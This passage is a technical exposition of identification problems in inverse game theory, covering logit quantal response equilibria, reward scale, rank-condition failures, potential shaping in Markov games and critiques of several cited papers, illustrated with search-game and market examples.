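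We still need to fix a scale even if we assume less about the noise. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2018) analyses games in which each player has two actions and a private shock, and the shocks can have almost any distribution. Under certain conditions, observed choices identify both the payoffs and the distribution of the shocks, but only up to one choice of zero point and unit.

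A more detailed noise model does not add further ambiguities of this kind either. A nested logit model sorts the options into groups, each of which can have its own noise scale. *Nested logit* (2026) explains that the analyst must fix exactly one of these scales, however many levels of groups there are, and that the estimated coefficients absorb the chosen value.

Hess describes an equivalent approach that fixes a coefficient and estimates the noise, which is most useful when the fixed coefficient is the one on cost. Suppose a logit model with τ = 1 gives travellers a coefficient of −0.05 per minute of travel and −0.2 per pound of cost. Multiplying everything by 5 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and makes the cost coefficient −1, the time coefficient −0.25 and the temperature 5. Utility is now measured in pounds, so saving a minute is worth 25 pence to these travellers and the noise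 in their choices has a temperature of £5. Hess complains that applied researchers often treat the two versions as rival models and credit one with a better fit.

This works for a game too if one of the features is a payment in money and each player values an extra dollar the same however much they are paid. Fixing the weight on that feature at 1 then puts the other rewards and the temperature in dollars. Without a payment or some other amount that the observer already knows in dollars, the estimates from a normalised model can't be converted into money.

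### When the true scale matters

Many predictions need only β. If a new game has the same players, features and temperature but different feature values, each payoff divided by τ is the inner product of the new feature values and β, and the logit equations depend on nothing else. For example, if the rules of the search game change so that a find in place 1 counts double, φ(1,1) becomes (2, 0). All four conventions in the table then predict that the searcher will choose place 1 with probability 43.6% and the hider will choose it with probability 16.3%. An observer who needs only such predictions can use whichever convention is easiest.

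The observer needs the true reward scale to predict the effect of changing the temperature to a particular value, but not the effect of changing it by a known proportion. If better information halves the players' temperature, β doubles whatever the scale, and the searcher chooses place 1 with probability 43.4%. But if the temperature changes to 0.2, the prediction depends on its previous value, which depends on the scale. With the length convention, the temperature falls from 0.323 to 0.2, and the searcher chooses place 1 with probability 45.5%. With the convention that τ is 1, it falls from 1 to 0.2, and the probability is 37.2%.

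The same difficulty arises when a known amount of money is added to one of the rewards. Suppose each find in place 2 now brings the searcher an extra dollar at the hider's expense, and the observer treats the numbers in the table as dollars. The hider's predicted probability of choosing place 1 is 64% with the length convention, 50% if θ2 is 1 and 46% if τ is 1. These predictions differ because a dollar is a large addition on one scale and a small one on another. An observer who saw the game played with the extra dollar could tell which scale was closest, so experiments with known money payoffs can measure temperature.

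Comparisons between people are the most common source of mistakes. Suppose a different searcher and hider play the search game, and the equations give β = (1.39, 0.69), half the values of the original pair. If the analyst sets the reward vector's length to 1 for each pair, both pairs have the same rewards and the new pair has twice the temperature, 0.645 instead of 0.323. Setting τ to 1 for both instead gives the new pair half the rewards. The analyst could report that the new pair is less careful or that it has less at stake, but either conclusion would come from the choice of convention.

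Normalising one pair is harmless, but normalising both in the same way assumes that they share a length or a temperature. Gao discusses a related mistake in models of how skills develop over time. Researchers sometimes fix the scale of skill again in each period, even when the model already determines how the scale in one period relates to the next. The repeated normalisation then restricts the model and can change its conclusions.

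Psychiatric researchers face this problem when they study anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure that often accompanies depression. A patient who chooses the more rewarding option less reliably may value rewards less or may choose more erratically. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, a review of this research, points out that in the logit rule, a higher temperature can offset a higher value. Choices in a single task of this kind therefore cannot show which of the two parameters differs between patients and healthy volunteers.

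Relative values are easier to compare because they do not depend on temperature. If one searcher values place 1 twice as much as place 2 and another values it three times as much, that difference holds whatever their temperatures. These ratios assume, however, that a miss is worth zero. In the game with rewards of 2 and 1, adding 1 to every payoff leaves play unchanged but lowers the ratio of the rewards from 2 to 1.5. Gao compares this to warming from 1°C to 11°C, which is a 1,000% increase in Celsius but only 3.6% in kelvin. An observer who is unsure of the zero can still compare differences between payoffs. The gain from finding the hider instead of missing is still twice as large in place 1 as in place 2.

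Even when the payoffs are known, rationality parameters can be compared only if the payoffs are in the same units. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that multiplying all payoffs by a number divides the fitted λ by that number. For the same reason, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) converts the payoffs from earlier experiments to expected cents before fitting them together. In one experiment a point was worth 40 cents, and in others it was a 1% chance of winning $2, worth 2 cents on average. If λ is 0.1 when payoffs are measured in cents, it is 4 when they are measured in the 40-cent points and 0.2 when they are measured in the 2-cent points. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) adjusts the payoffs that participants see, partly to make λ comparable between types of game.

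A person's λ may change with the stakes, even after payoffs are converted to the same units. With λ fixed, a logit player chooses more accurately when all payoffs are ten times as large. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) remarks that this makes sense if people play differently depending on how much money is involved. If they play exactly the same way at both stakes, the temperature (1/λ) must have risen tenfold too, and a λ measured at low stakes would predict the wrong play at high stakes.

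## How the rank condition fails and what can still be learned

If X lacks full column rank, knowing the length of the reward vector is not enough to recover the rewards and the temperature. Depending on the cause, the observer may be missing only a number that is not needed to predict behaviour, or may be unable to tell whether a player wants to meet the opponent or avoid them.

### Constant and redundant features

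A constant feature, which gives X a column of zeros, could represent a fee that the hider pays the searcher in every round of the search game. Neither player can change the fee by choosing a different place, so it does not affect their choices. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the fee is large, zero or negative, or which player profits from the game on average.

Features can add up to a constant even if none of them is constant. Suppose the list includes "the players choose the same place" and "the players choose different places". Exactly one of these equals 1 in every round, so their sum is always 1. Their columns in X are therefore negatives of each other, and adding the same amount to both weights is equivalent to adding a fee. Any set of categories that covers every case has this problem, which statisticians call the dummy variable trap. The usual solution is to drop one category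 and measure the others relative to it.

Redundant features do even less harm. If one feature is a combination of the others for every action pair, the observer can shift weight between them without changing any payoff. The payoff matrix may therefore be identifiable even though the weights are not. The ambiguity in the weights matters only if the observer wants to predict play in a new game where that relationship between the features no longer holds.

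### Too many free payoffs

With an unrestricted payoff matrix, the equations leave mn − (m + n − 2) = (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1 directions undetermined. One direction adds the same constant to every payoff. The other (m − 1)(n − 1) are matrices like F in the search game, whose rows average to zero under the column player's strategy and whose columns average to zero under the row player's. We can build such a matrix by choosing all the entries outside the last row and column freely, then filling in the rest so that the averages are zero.

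| Actions per player | Payoffs | Equations | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 400 | 38 | 362 |

When each player has two actions, half of the directions are free. With 20 actions each, about 90% are, because the number of payoffs grows much faster than the number of equations available to the observer.

The missing information is about how the players' actions interact. To see this, take any observed strategies μ and ν and any temperature τ, and consider the payoffs

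Q(a,b) = τ log μ(a) − τ log ν(b).

Whatever the column player does, action a is worth τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) more to the row player than action 1, so a logit response gives exactly μ. Similarly, the column player's logit response is ν. This game fits the observed play perfectly, although neither player's incentives depend on what the other does. With unrestricted payoffs, an observer therefore cannot show that the players are responding to each other.

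It also follows that any two strategies that give every action a positive probability are a logit QRE of some zero-sum game. Without restrictions on the payoffs, a single equilibrium can't provide evidence against the model.

### Features that coincide on average

X can lack full rank even with few features and no redundant ones. Suppose two companies compete for market share, and each chooses among ten advertising campaigns, some of which use television. The observer uses three features: whether company A advertises on television, whether company B does, and whether both do. There are 18 equations for three unknown weights, but the rank of X is at most 2.

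Suppose company A uses television half the time and company B uses it 40% of the time. If A gains 10 points of market share from B whenever both are on television, then A gains 10 × 0.4 = 4 points on average by going on television, and B loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 points on average by doing so. Suppose instead that A gains 4 points whenever it uses television and another 5 whenever B does, with no extra effect when both do. Both companies have the same average incentives in the two cases, so they behave the same way. In X, the column for "both" is 0.4 times the column for A plus 0.5 times the column for B.

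The same thing happens whenever the list includes a feature of the row player's action, a feature of the column player's action, and the product of the two. This setup is standard in regression because analysts who include an interaction usually include its parts as well. Leaving out one of the parts can restore full rank, but the answer is right only if the true weight on that part is zero.

The multipliers 0.4 and 0.5 are the frequencies with which the companies use television. If the companies behaved differently, X would still lack full rank, but its null direction would change, so observing the same company against several opponents can help.

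### Symmetric games

The search game with θ1 = θ2 is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. As shown earlier, both players then choose each place half the time. Their play reveals only that θ1 = θ2, so (1, 1) is a null direction and the temperature could be any positive number. When the hider splits evenly, the searcher expects the same payoff from both places whatever the stakes, so a careful searcher and a careless one behave identically.

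Knowing the temperature doesn't help here, since the common reward could still be any number. Knowing the length C of the reward vector leaves two possibilities, (0.71C, 0.71C) and (−0.71C, −0.71C), and both fit at every temperature. The observer therefore can't tell whether the searcher wants to find the hider or to avoid a hider who wants to be found.

An observer learns even less from rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one feature marks a win for the row player and another marks a loss. Each player chooses each action a third of the time, whatever the weights on winning and losing, because every action wins against one of the opponent's actions and loses to another. There are four equations for two unknowns, but every entry of X is zero, so the observer cannot learn even the ratio of the two weights.

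In these games, the rank condition fails because each player faces only one mixed strategy, and the features' averages under it don't differ in the ways the observer needs. Liao and colleagues link a failure of the condition to players who do not explore the action space enough. That explanation doesn't fit symmetric matching pennies, where each of the four action pairs occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so the players explore as evenly as possible.

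With more than two places, the rank condition for the search game can still fail, but as with two, only when all the places are worth the same. If each place has its own reward, a null direction must be proportional to 1/ν(a) to satisfy the searcher's equations and to 1/μ(a) to satisfy the hider's. Both can hold only if the players use the same strategy, which requires equal rewards. Exact equality is unlikely, but near equality is also a problem when the record of play is limited.

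### The shape of the identified set

Suppose first that the observer knows τ. Let β be the shortest solution of Xβ = y. The rewards that fit the play are

θ = τβ + v,

where v is zero or any null direction. If X has rank r, the null directions fill a space of dimension d − r, so the solutions form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. This is called an affine subspace, and it extends without limit.

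To keep the estimates stable and avoid overfitting, Liao and colleagues bound the set by requiring the squared length of θ to be at most M. Suppose the search game has a third feature that is always 1, and τ is 1. The solutions are then (2.77, 1.39, s) for any number s. With M = 16, s must lie between −2.53 and 2.53. These limits come from M, not from the play, so a different M would move them. With M = 9, no solution would remain, because the first two weights alone have a squared length of 9.61.

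If the observer knows the length C of the reward vector but not the temperature, the set has a different shape. The shortest solution β is perpendicular to every null direction, because otherwise subtracting some of that direction would make it shorter. By Pythagoras' theorem,

C² = τ²‖β‖² + ‖v‖².

If play is not uniform, β is not zero, and this equation limits the temperature to the range 0 < τ ≤ C/‖β‖. The temperature is highest when v is zero and falls as v gets longer. It can come arbitrarily close to zero but cannot reach it, because the model requires a positive temperature.

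In the search game with the constant feature, β is (2.77, 1.39, 0), with length 3.10. If the reward vector has length 1, the temperature can be any positive value up to 1/3.10 = 0.323. The following rewards all produce the same play.

| τ | θ1 | θ2 | Weight on the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.323 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.832 | 0.416 | 0.368 or −0.368 |
| 0.2 | 0.555 | 0.277 | 0.785 or −0.785 |
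| 0.1 | 0.277 | 0.139 | 0.951 or −0.951 |

Before the constant feature was added, the same length gave a single temperature of 0.323. The feature has no effect on behaviour, but it might account for some unknown part of the length. Extra information about its weight narrows the range of possible temperatures. For example, if the observer knows that the weight is between −0.5 and 0.5, τ must be between 0.279 and 0.323. If the observer knows that the weight is zero, the feature can be dropped and τ is again 0.323.

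When there is only one null direction, as here, the identified set is half an ellipse. Virk and colleagues point out that the length constraint makes the set non-convex, so a point between two solutions need not be a solution. For example, both solutions with τ = 0.1 have length 1, but their average, (0.277, 0.139, 0), has length 0.31. An analyst who finds several solutions therefore shouldn't average them.

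If play is uniform, β is zero, so the limit on the temperature disappears. Every null direction of length C then fits at every temperature. The table below summarises the possibilities when the rewards are not all zero.

| What the observer knows | Full column rank | Rank failure, play not uniform | Rank failure, uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature τ | One reward vector | τβ plus any null direction | Any null direction |
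| The length C | One reward vector and one τ | Half an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with 0 < τ ≤ C/‖β‖ | Any null direction of length C, with any τ |
| Neither | A ray | τβ plus any null direction, for every τ | Any null direction, with any τ |

Virk and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the temperature when they construct confidence sets for cases where the rank condition fails. If play is not uniform, the length constraint implies such a limit, but an observer with a finite sample can only estimate it. If play is uniform, the limit has to come from outside the game.

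### What the observer can still learn

When the rank condition fails, play can still identify some combinations of the reward weights. Let c·θ = c1θ1 + … + cdθd be a combination with chosen numbers c1 to cd. If τ is known, play identifies c·θ if and only if c lies in the row space of X, meaning that c is a sum of multiples of the rows of X.

To see why, suppose c is such a sum, so that c = Xᵀw for some vector w. Then

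c·θ = w·(Xθ) = τ(w·y),

and the observer can calculate the right-hand side. If c is not in the row space, there is a null direction v for which c·v is not zero. Moving θ along v then changes c·θ to any value we like without changing the play. An observer can therefore test a combination by checking that c·v is zero for every null direction v.

In the advertising example, let wA and wB be the weights on television advertising by A and B, and let wAB be the weight on both advertising there. The observer can learn wA + 0.4wAB, the average amount that A gains by going on television, and wB + 0.5wAB, the average amount that B loses by going on television. Suppose these are 6 and 3. The weights could be wA = 6, wB = 3 and wAB = 0, in which case the effect of A's advertising doesn't depend on what B does. They could also be wA = 2, wB = −2 and wAB = 10, in which case B gains 2 points by going on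 television alone but loses 8 if A is on television too. The companies' average incentives are the same in both cases, even though the markets are very different.

The rows of X are averages over the opponent's strategy, so play shows how much a player gains by switching actions against the opponent's usual mix, but may not show the gain against any one of the opponent's actions.

If τ is unknown, the observer can calculate only (c·θ)/τ. This gives the sign of c·θ and the ratio of two such combinations if the denominator isn't zero. In the advertising example, A's average gain is twice B's average loss at every temperature. In the search game with a constant feature, θ1 is twice θ2 in every row of the table. If the length C is also known, the upper limit on τ limits the size of each combination. In the search game, θ1 can therefore be at most 0.894, although it can be arbitrarily close to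 zero.

### When predictions fail

A constant feature doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change choices in any game. Null directions that change the payoffs unevenly can make predictions much worse. An example is the earlier search game with τ = 1 when the observer doesn't know that the payoff is zero if the players choose different places. All four payoffs are then free, and adding t times the earlier matrix F, with rows (2, −1) and (−2, 1), leaves the equilibrium unchanged for every t.

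Suppose a new rule forces the hider to choose place 1. With the original payoffs, the searcher gains 2.77 by choosing place 1 instead of place 2. Adding tF raises the searcher's payoff from place 1 by 2t and lowers the payoff from place 2 by 2t, so the gain becomes 2.77 + 4t. The searcher's logit response to the new rule therefore depends on t. The table also shows the response if the rule forces the hider to choose place 2.

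| t | Top row of payoffs | Bottom row of payoffs | Searcher chooses place 1, hider forced to place 1 | Searcher chooses place 1, hider forced to place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.77, −1 | −2, 2.39 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 2.77, 0 | 0, 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| −0.69 | 1.39, 0.69 | 1.39, 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.77, 1 | 2, 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The original payoffs predict that the searcher will almost always follow the hider to place 1. With t = −1, the searcher will usually go to the other place. At t = −log 2, or about −0.69, the two rows of payoffs are identical, so the searcher's choice does not affect the payoff. Apart from a constant, this is the game without interaction described earlier. The observed play is the same in all four cases.

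The predictions differ less if the hider's behaviour changes only a little. If the hider chooses place 1 with probability p, the searcher's gain from choosing place 1 is

(4.16 + 6t)(p − 1/3).

At the observed p = 1/3, the gain is zero for every t. Away from that value, the gains under different payoff matrices differ in proportion to the distance of p from 1/3. If the hider moves to p = 0.4, the searcher chooses place 1 with probability 0.57 for t = 0 and 0.47 for t = −1. The difference is smaller than before, but the observer still cannot predict whether the searcher will visit place 1 more or less often.

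Predictions can also fail when both players remain free to choose. Suppose the payoff rises by 1 when both players choose place 2. If t is 0, the searcher chooses place 1 with probability 0.49 in the new equilibrium, and the hider chooses it with probability 0.46. If t is −1, these probabilities are 0.32 and 0.42.

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to entropy-regularised games, whose solution is a QRE, because each such game has only one equilibrium. But that equilibrium doesn't uniquely determine the payoffs, since all the matrices in the table have the same unique QRE.

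Liao and colleagues suggest using estimated rewards to simulate alternative market scenarios and to design fairer policies for pricing algorithms. Such simulations predict what companies would do under conditions that the observer has not seen. If X lacks full rank, two reward vectors that explain the current market equally well can lead to opposite predictions.

One response is to work with the whole identified set. Barbara and colleagues describe this as the aim of inverse game theory and list counterfactual analysis among its uses. The observer would calculate the prediction for every reward vector in the set and report the range. In the search game with free payoffs, the range for a hider forced to place 1 covers every probability between 0 and 1. Limiting the squared length of the payoffs to 16 narrows it only to between 0.007 and 0.993. The wide range correctly reflects that almost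 nothing about this question can be learned from the observed play.

### A simulation that recovers play but not rewards

Liao and colleagues tested their method on a case where the rank condition fails, which they call Setup II. Each player had six actions, and the payoffs depended on six features with true weights of 0.8, −0.6, 0.75, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.5. They set the temperature to 2 and gave the method this value. They drew between 1,000 and 1,000,000 samples of play from the equilibrium and repeated the experiment 100 times for each sample size. Each time, the method returned one reward vector from those that approximately fitted the data and had a squared length of at most 4.

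As the sample grew, the equilibrium computed from the estimated payoffs converged to the true one, but the estimated weights and payoff matrix did not converge to their true values. All three converged in Setup I, a comparison experiment with two features and full rank.

It is harder to say why the rank condition failed, because the description of the experiment lists the weights and the number of features but does not define the features. A shortage of equations was not the cause, since there were more equations than unknowns, as noted earlier. Redundant features alone cannot explain the failure either. If one feature had been a combination of the others, the weights would have been ambiguous, but the estimated payoff matrix would still have converged to the true one.

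The null direction must therefore have changed some payoffs. It could have added the same constant to all of them or changed them by amounts that averaged out under the players' strategies. Features drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never allow either. Virk and colleagues drew their features from a normal distribution, and their estimated weights converged to the true ones. The features in Setup II probably had some special structure, such as the symmetry of rock-paper-scissors or an interaction term included alongside its component features.

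Liao and colleagues conclude that the estimated payoffs remain a valid explanation of the players' behaviour. This is true of the behaviour they observed, but every reward vector in the identified set reproduces that behaviour by definition, so a good fit is not evidence that the method has found the right one. A stronger test would change the game or fix one player's strategy, then compare the predictions with what the players do. The payoff matrices in the table for the search game would all fit the observed behaviour, but at most one of them could pass this stronger test.

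### Choosing the shortest reward vector

When an application needs a single reward vector, Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the shortest one that fits. If τ is known, they calculate this vector, τβ, as τX⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of X. The pseudoinverse generalises the ordinary inverse and exists for every matrix. Here it gives the solution with no component along any null direction. They argue that this choice avoids unnecessarily large weights, reduces overfitting and makes the calculation more stable.

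These are practical advantages, but they are not evidence about the players. The observed play fits every solution equally well, so the preference for short vectors is a convention, like setting τ to 1 when the scale is unknown. For a constant feature the convention is harmless, since it sets the weight to zero and has no effect on predictions. In the search game with four free payoffs and τ = 1, it selects this matrix:

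Q = [ 0.35  −0.35 ]
    [ 0.35  −0.35 ]

This is the matrix for t = −0.69 with a constant subtracted, and in it the searcher's choice doesn't affect the payoff. If the true payoffs are the original ones, the searcher would choose place 1 with probability 0.94 when the hider is forced to go there, but the shortest solution predicts 0.50. The shortest solution also doesn't show that the searcher is trying to find the hider.

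The shortest solution also depends on the units of the features. Suppose two features always have the same value, so the observer can learn only their combined effect. The shortest solution assigns half of that effect to each. If the observer changes the units of one feature so that its values are ten times as large, the shortest solution assigns that feature 99% of the effect. Changing the units does not affect the game, but it would change the prediction for a new game in which only one of the features is present.

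When the temperature is unknown and the observer knows the length C, choosing v = 0 also selects τ = C/‖β‖, the highest temperature in the identified set. An analyst who uses the pseudoinverse and then rescales the result to length C will therefore report the noisiest players consistent with the evidence. In the search game with a constant feature, this gives a temperature of 0.323. If the true weight on the constant is 0.951, the correct temperature is 0.1, less than a third of the estimate.

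Liao and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the estimate converges to the shortest solution, which need not be the one that produced the play. The theorem requires the rows of X to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as equations. Setup II has six features and ten equations, so the theorem does not cover it.

*Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another selection rule for games with several players, based on an incenter, a point chosen to lie well inside the set of parameters that fit. Such a rule makes sense when inequalities give the set boundaries, as Nash equilibrium conditions do. The equations for a logit QRE with a known temperature instead give an affine subspace, which has no boundaries unless the observer adds some, for example by limiting the length of θ.

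When τ is known, combinations in the row space of X have the same value at every solution, so all these rules give the same values for them. An analyst can therefore report a selected reward vector and mark which combinations of its entries come from the play and which come from the rule. In the advertising example, A's average gain from television and B's average loss would come from the play, and the extra effect when both advertise would come from the rule.

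## Games that unfold over time

When the same opponents meet repeatedly, a choice can affect what they face next as well as what they earn now. Liao and colleagues give the example of retailers who set prices and manage inventories over several periods, where today's decisions affect how much stock each has tomorrow. An observer who analysed each period as a separate game would mistake the future value of that stock for part of today's profit.

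### States and continuation values

A zero-sum Markov game has a set of states, such as the retailers' possible stock levels. In state s, the players choose actions a and b at the same time. The row player receives a reward r(s,a,b), and the column player loses the same amount. The game then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a,b). Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per period.

Two Bellman equations describe what an action pair and a state are worth:

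Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b)V(s′)

V(s) = Σ μ(a|s)Q(s,a,b)ν(b|s) + τH(μ(s)) − τH(ν(s))

The Q-function adds the immediate reward to the discounted continuation value. V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the entropy bonuses. In a QRE, both players play logit responses in every state, with Q(s,a,b) in place of the payoff matrix. Liao and colleagues study games with a fixed number of steps, in which rewards and strategies can differ from step to step. Virk and colleagues study games that never end, in which the players use the same strategies whenever they return to a state.

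### How extra states add equations

Each state supplies m + n − 2 equations. If the same weights θ describe Q in every state, the observer can stack these equations into one system, so one state can supply information that another lacks.

Suppose the players play the search game every day, a find in either place is worth 2, and τ is 1. Each day is equally likely to be clear or foggy. On foggy days the searcher can't see the hider in place 2, so a find is possible only in place 1. The players can't influence the weather, so the continuation value is the same for every action pair and cancels out of the equations, which compare one action with another.

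| Weather | Searcher chooses place 1 | Hider chooses place 1 | What play reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.500 | 0.500 | θ1 = θ2 |
| Foggy | 0.612 | 0.227 | θ1 = 2τ |

Neither state's matrix has full rank on its own. The null direction is (1, 1) on clear days and (0, 1) on foggy days. No direction is null in both states, so the stacked matrix has rank 2 and θ/τ must be (2, 2).

Stacking the states' equations works only because the states share weights. If a find had separate weights on clear and foggy days, each state's equations would have to identify that state's weights on their own.

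Extra states can't determine the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards and τ by k also multiplies Q and V by k, so play stays the same in every state.

### From Q back to rewards

Once the observer has Q, the rewards follow from the Bellman equation:

r(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b)V(s′)

The observer calculates V from Q, the observed strategies and the temperature, and can estimate the transition probabilities from how often each state follows another. This step requires the full Q-function, but play reveals only differences in Q between actions. In the weather game with γ = 0.9, the continuation value adds 6.35 to every entry of Q. An observer who builds Q from the two find features alone recovers the correct weights but misses the 6.35. The Bellman equation then gives rewards of 1.37 for a find and −0.63 for a miss, instead of 2 and 0.

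The discount factor γ also has to come from a source other than the observed play. The logit equations for Q do not contain γ, so an observer who places no restrictions on the rewards can choose any γ below 1 and calculate rewards that fit the play exactly.

### An additive ambiguity

The missing 6.35 is an instance of a more general problem. Add any number c(s) to every entry of Q in state s. Both players' incentives stay the same, V(s) rises by c(s), and the reward that the Bellman equation returns changes by

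c(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b)c(s′).

Researchers call this change potential shaping. If actions affect the next state, potential shaping can alter their rewards by different amounts without altering play.

A single decision-maker is enough to show how misleading this can be. A firm outside a market can enter or stay out, and a firm inside can stay or leave. Take γ = 0.9, and let c be 0 outside the market and 10 inside. Starting from a firm whose rewards are all zero, shaping gives these rewards:

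| Choice | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 |

Under the shaped rewards, a firm pays 9 to enter, earns 1 for each period it stays, and sells its assets for 10 when it leaves. Selling the assets next period is worth 9 today, which equals the cost of entry. Staying earns 1 and keeps that 9, which together equal the 10 from leaving now. The firm is therefore indifferent between its options in every state and chooses each half the time, as it would if all rewards were zero.

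The two firms would also respond in the same way to an entry subsidy of 1, because the difference between their rewards would still have the same form. But if γ fell to 0.5, with τ = 1, the firm with the shaped rewards would leave with probability 0.98 and enter with probability 0.02. The firm with zero rewards would still choose at random.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a decision-maker's rewards from its behaviour, has studied this ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one expert's behaviour is compatible with any value function, which leaves one free number per state. A zero-sum game leaves more free numbers per state, because the interaction between the players' actions is also hidden. With eight states and five actions per player, an unrestricted reward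 function has 200 entries, and play in a single equilibrium leaves 8 × 17 = 136 directions free even if τ, γ and the transitions are known.

### What a second environment adds

The firm's response to a lower discount factor suggests a remedy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by watching behavior under the same rewards with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues consider experts who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount rates.

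*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The observer can't identify the rewards if one shaping function c in the first environment and another, e, in the second change them in the same way. For the same transitions and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, this means that

c(s) − 0.9 Σ P(s′|s,a)c(s′) = e(s) − 0.5 Σ P(s′|s,a)e(s′)

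for every state and action. In the firm's problem, staying put gives 0.1c = 0.5e both outside and inside the market, so c must be five times e. Substituting this into the equation for entering gives

5e(out) − 4.5e(in) = e(out) − 0.5e(in),

and hence e(out) = e(in). The only remaining change adds the same amount to all four rewards, which does not affect behaviour.

A second environment is less informative if actions don't influence the next state, as when the state is the weather. Shaping can then add any amount that depends only on the state to the rewards, under either discount factor. The observer therefore can't determine the level of rewards in each state, but can still compare the rewards of different actions within a state.

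These results don't remove the scale ambiguity, and they concern a single agent. In a game, a new discount factor can change the opponent's strategy as well as the agent's, so the observer has to account for both.

### Restrictions from economics

Economists often observe only one environment and don't know the discount factor. In a standard model of repeated choice, the unknowns then outnumber the equations by one per state, plus one for the discount factor (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*). Economists usually close this gap by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state and assuming a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Setting a firm's sale value to zero in this way can change the model's predictions about a new policy.

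Hao and colleagues replace this normalisation with restrictions from economic theory, for example that profits rise with market conditions or that costs are proportional to an input price. In one example, a firm decides whether to operate in a market, and the observer knows its variable profit but not its fixed cost, entry cost or sale value. The model has 16 unknown rewards. If the costs and sale value do not depend on market demand, the system has rank 14, which is enough to identify the discount factor but not all the rewards. If the fixed and entry costs are also proportional to a known cost measure, the rank rises to 16 and the observer can recover all the rewards as well.

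They also apply the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Assuming only that rewards rise with market profitability, they find that the discount factor is between 0.681 and 0.848 for fields where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time. This whole range is below the values most studies assume.

The same approach extends to games with several firms. If rivals' past actions don't affect current profits, and it doesn't matter which rival takes which action, the observer can identify a separate discount factor for each firm.

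Hao and colleagues set the scale of the noise to one. This does not affect the estimated discount factor when the restrictions have no units, such as "this cost is twice that one". A restriction that contains an amount of money is different because it also determines how large the noise is in dollars.

### Linear features in Markov games

Liao and colleagues assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the same d features, which guarantees that Q is linear in them too. They state that Q is unique if and only if the stacked matrix has rank d at every step (Proposition 3.4), and that the reward function at step h is unique if and only if this condition holds at step h and all later steps (Proposition 3.5).

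The assumption about transitions makes the rank condition impossible to satisfy. If P(s′|s,a,b) is the inner product of φ(s,a,b) and a vector π(s′), then summing over all next states gives

φ(s,a,b)·Σ π(s′) = 1,

because probabilities add up to one. The features can therefore always be combined into a constant, and a constant is a null direction in every state. If it is the only one, the observer knows the rewards at each step except for a harmless added constant. But the rewards are never unique in the sense of the two propositions.

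Suppose we drop the assumption about transitions and keep only the assumption that Q is linear. The rank condition can then hold, and it is sufficient for unique rewards. However, the "only if" part of Proposition 3.5 is still wrong. Write Q_h, V_h and r_h for the functions at step h. The Bellman equation is

r_h = Q_h − γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b)V_{h+1}(s′),

and V_{h+1} depends only on Q_{h+1}, τ and the observed strategies at step h + 1. Rank failures from step h + 2 onwards therefore can't affect r_h. If Q_{h+2} is ambiguous, the reward at step h + 1 adjusts to keep Q_{h+1} the same.

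The reward r_h may still be unique when the rank condition fails at step h + 1. In each state, a null direction changes Q by a constant k(s) plus a matrix that averages to zero against both players' strategies. The matrix does not affect V, so V changes by k(s). So r_h is unique if and only if Q_h is unique and every null direction at step h + 1 satisfies Σ P(s′|s,a,b)k(s′) = 0 for all states and actions.

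A search game with two steps, two states and τ = 1 gives a counterexample to Proposition 3.5, in which r_1 is unique although Q_2 is not. Two features mark finds in places 1 and 2. A third equals the earlier matrix F, with rows (2, −1) and (−2, 1), in one state and −F in the other. The weights for Q at step 2 are (2.77, 1.39, 0). In both states the searcher then chooses place 1 half the time and the hider chooses it a third of the time, so the third feature averages to zero and any weight on it fits the same play. V is 0.98 in both states for every such weight. At step 1 the weights are (1, 0, 0) and the stacked matrix has rank 3, so Q_1 is unique, and therefore r_1 = Q_1 − 0.98γ is too.

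### A known length for the wrong quantity

Virk and colleagues assume that Q is linear in known features and place no such restriction on the transitions. This avoids the unwanted constant, so full rank is possible. However, Q may not be linear in those features even when the rewards depend on only a few of them, because Q also reflects where each action leads. In the weather game, Q contained a constant that no combination of the two features could produce.

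They fix the scale by assuming that the observer knows the length of θ, which now contains the weights on Q. Their Proposition 5.2 then extends their theorem for one-shot games to the stacked matrix. The proof is the same, but the assumption is harder to satisfy. An observer might know what a firm pays to enter a market, but Q also includes the discounted value of being in the market, which depends on the discount factor, the transitions and future play.

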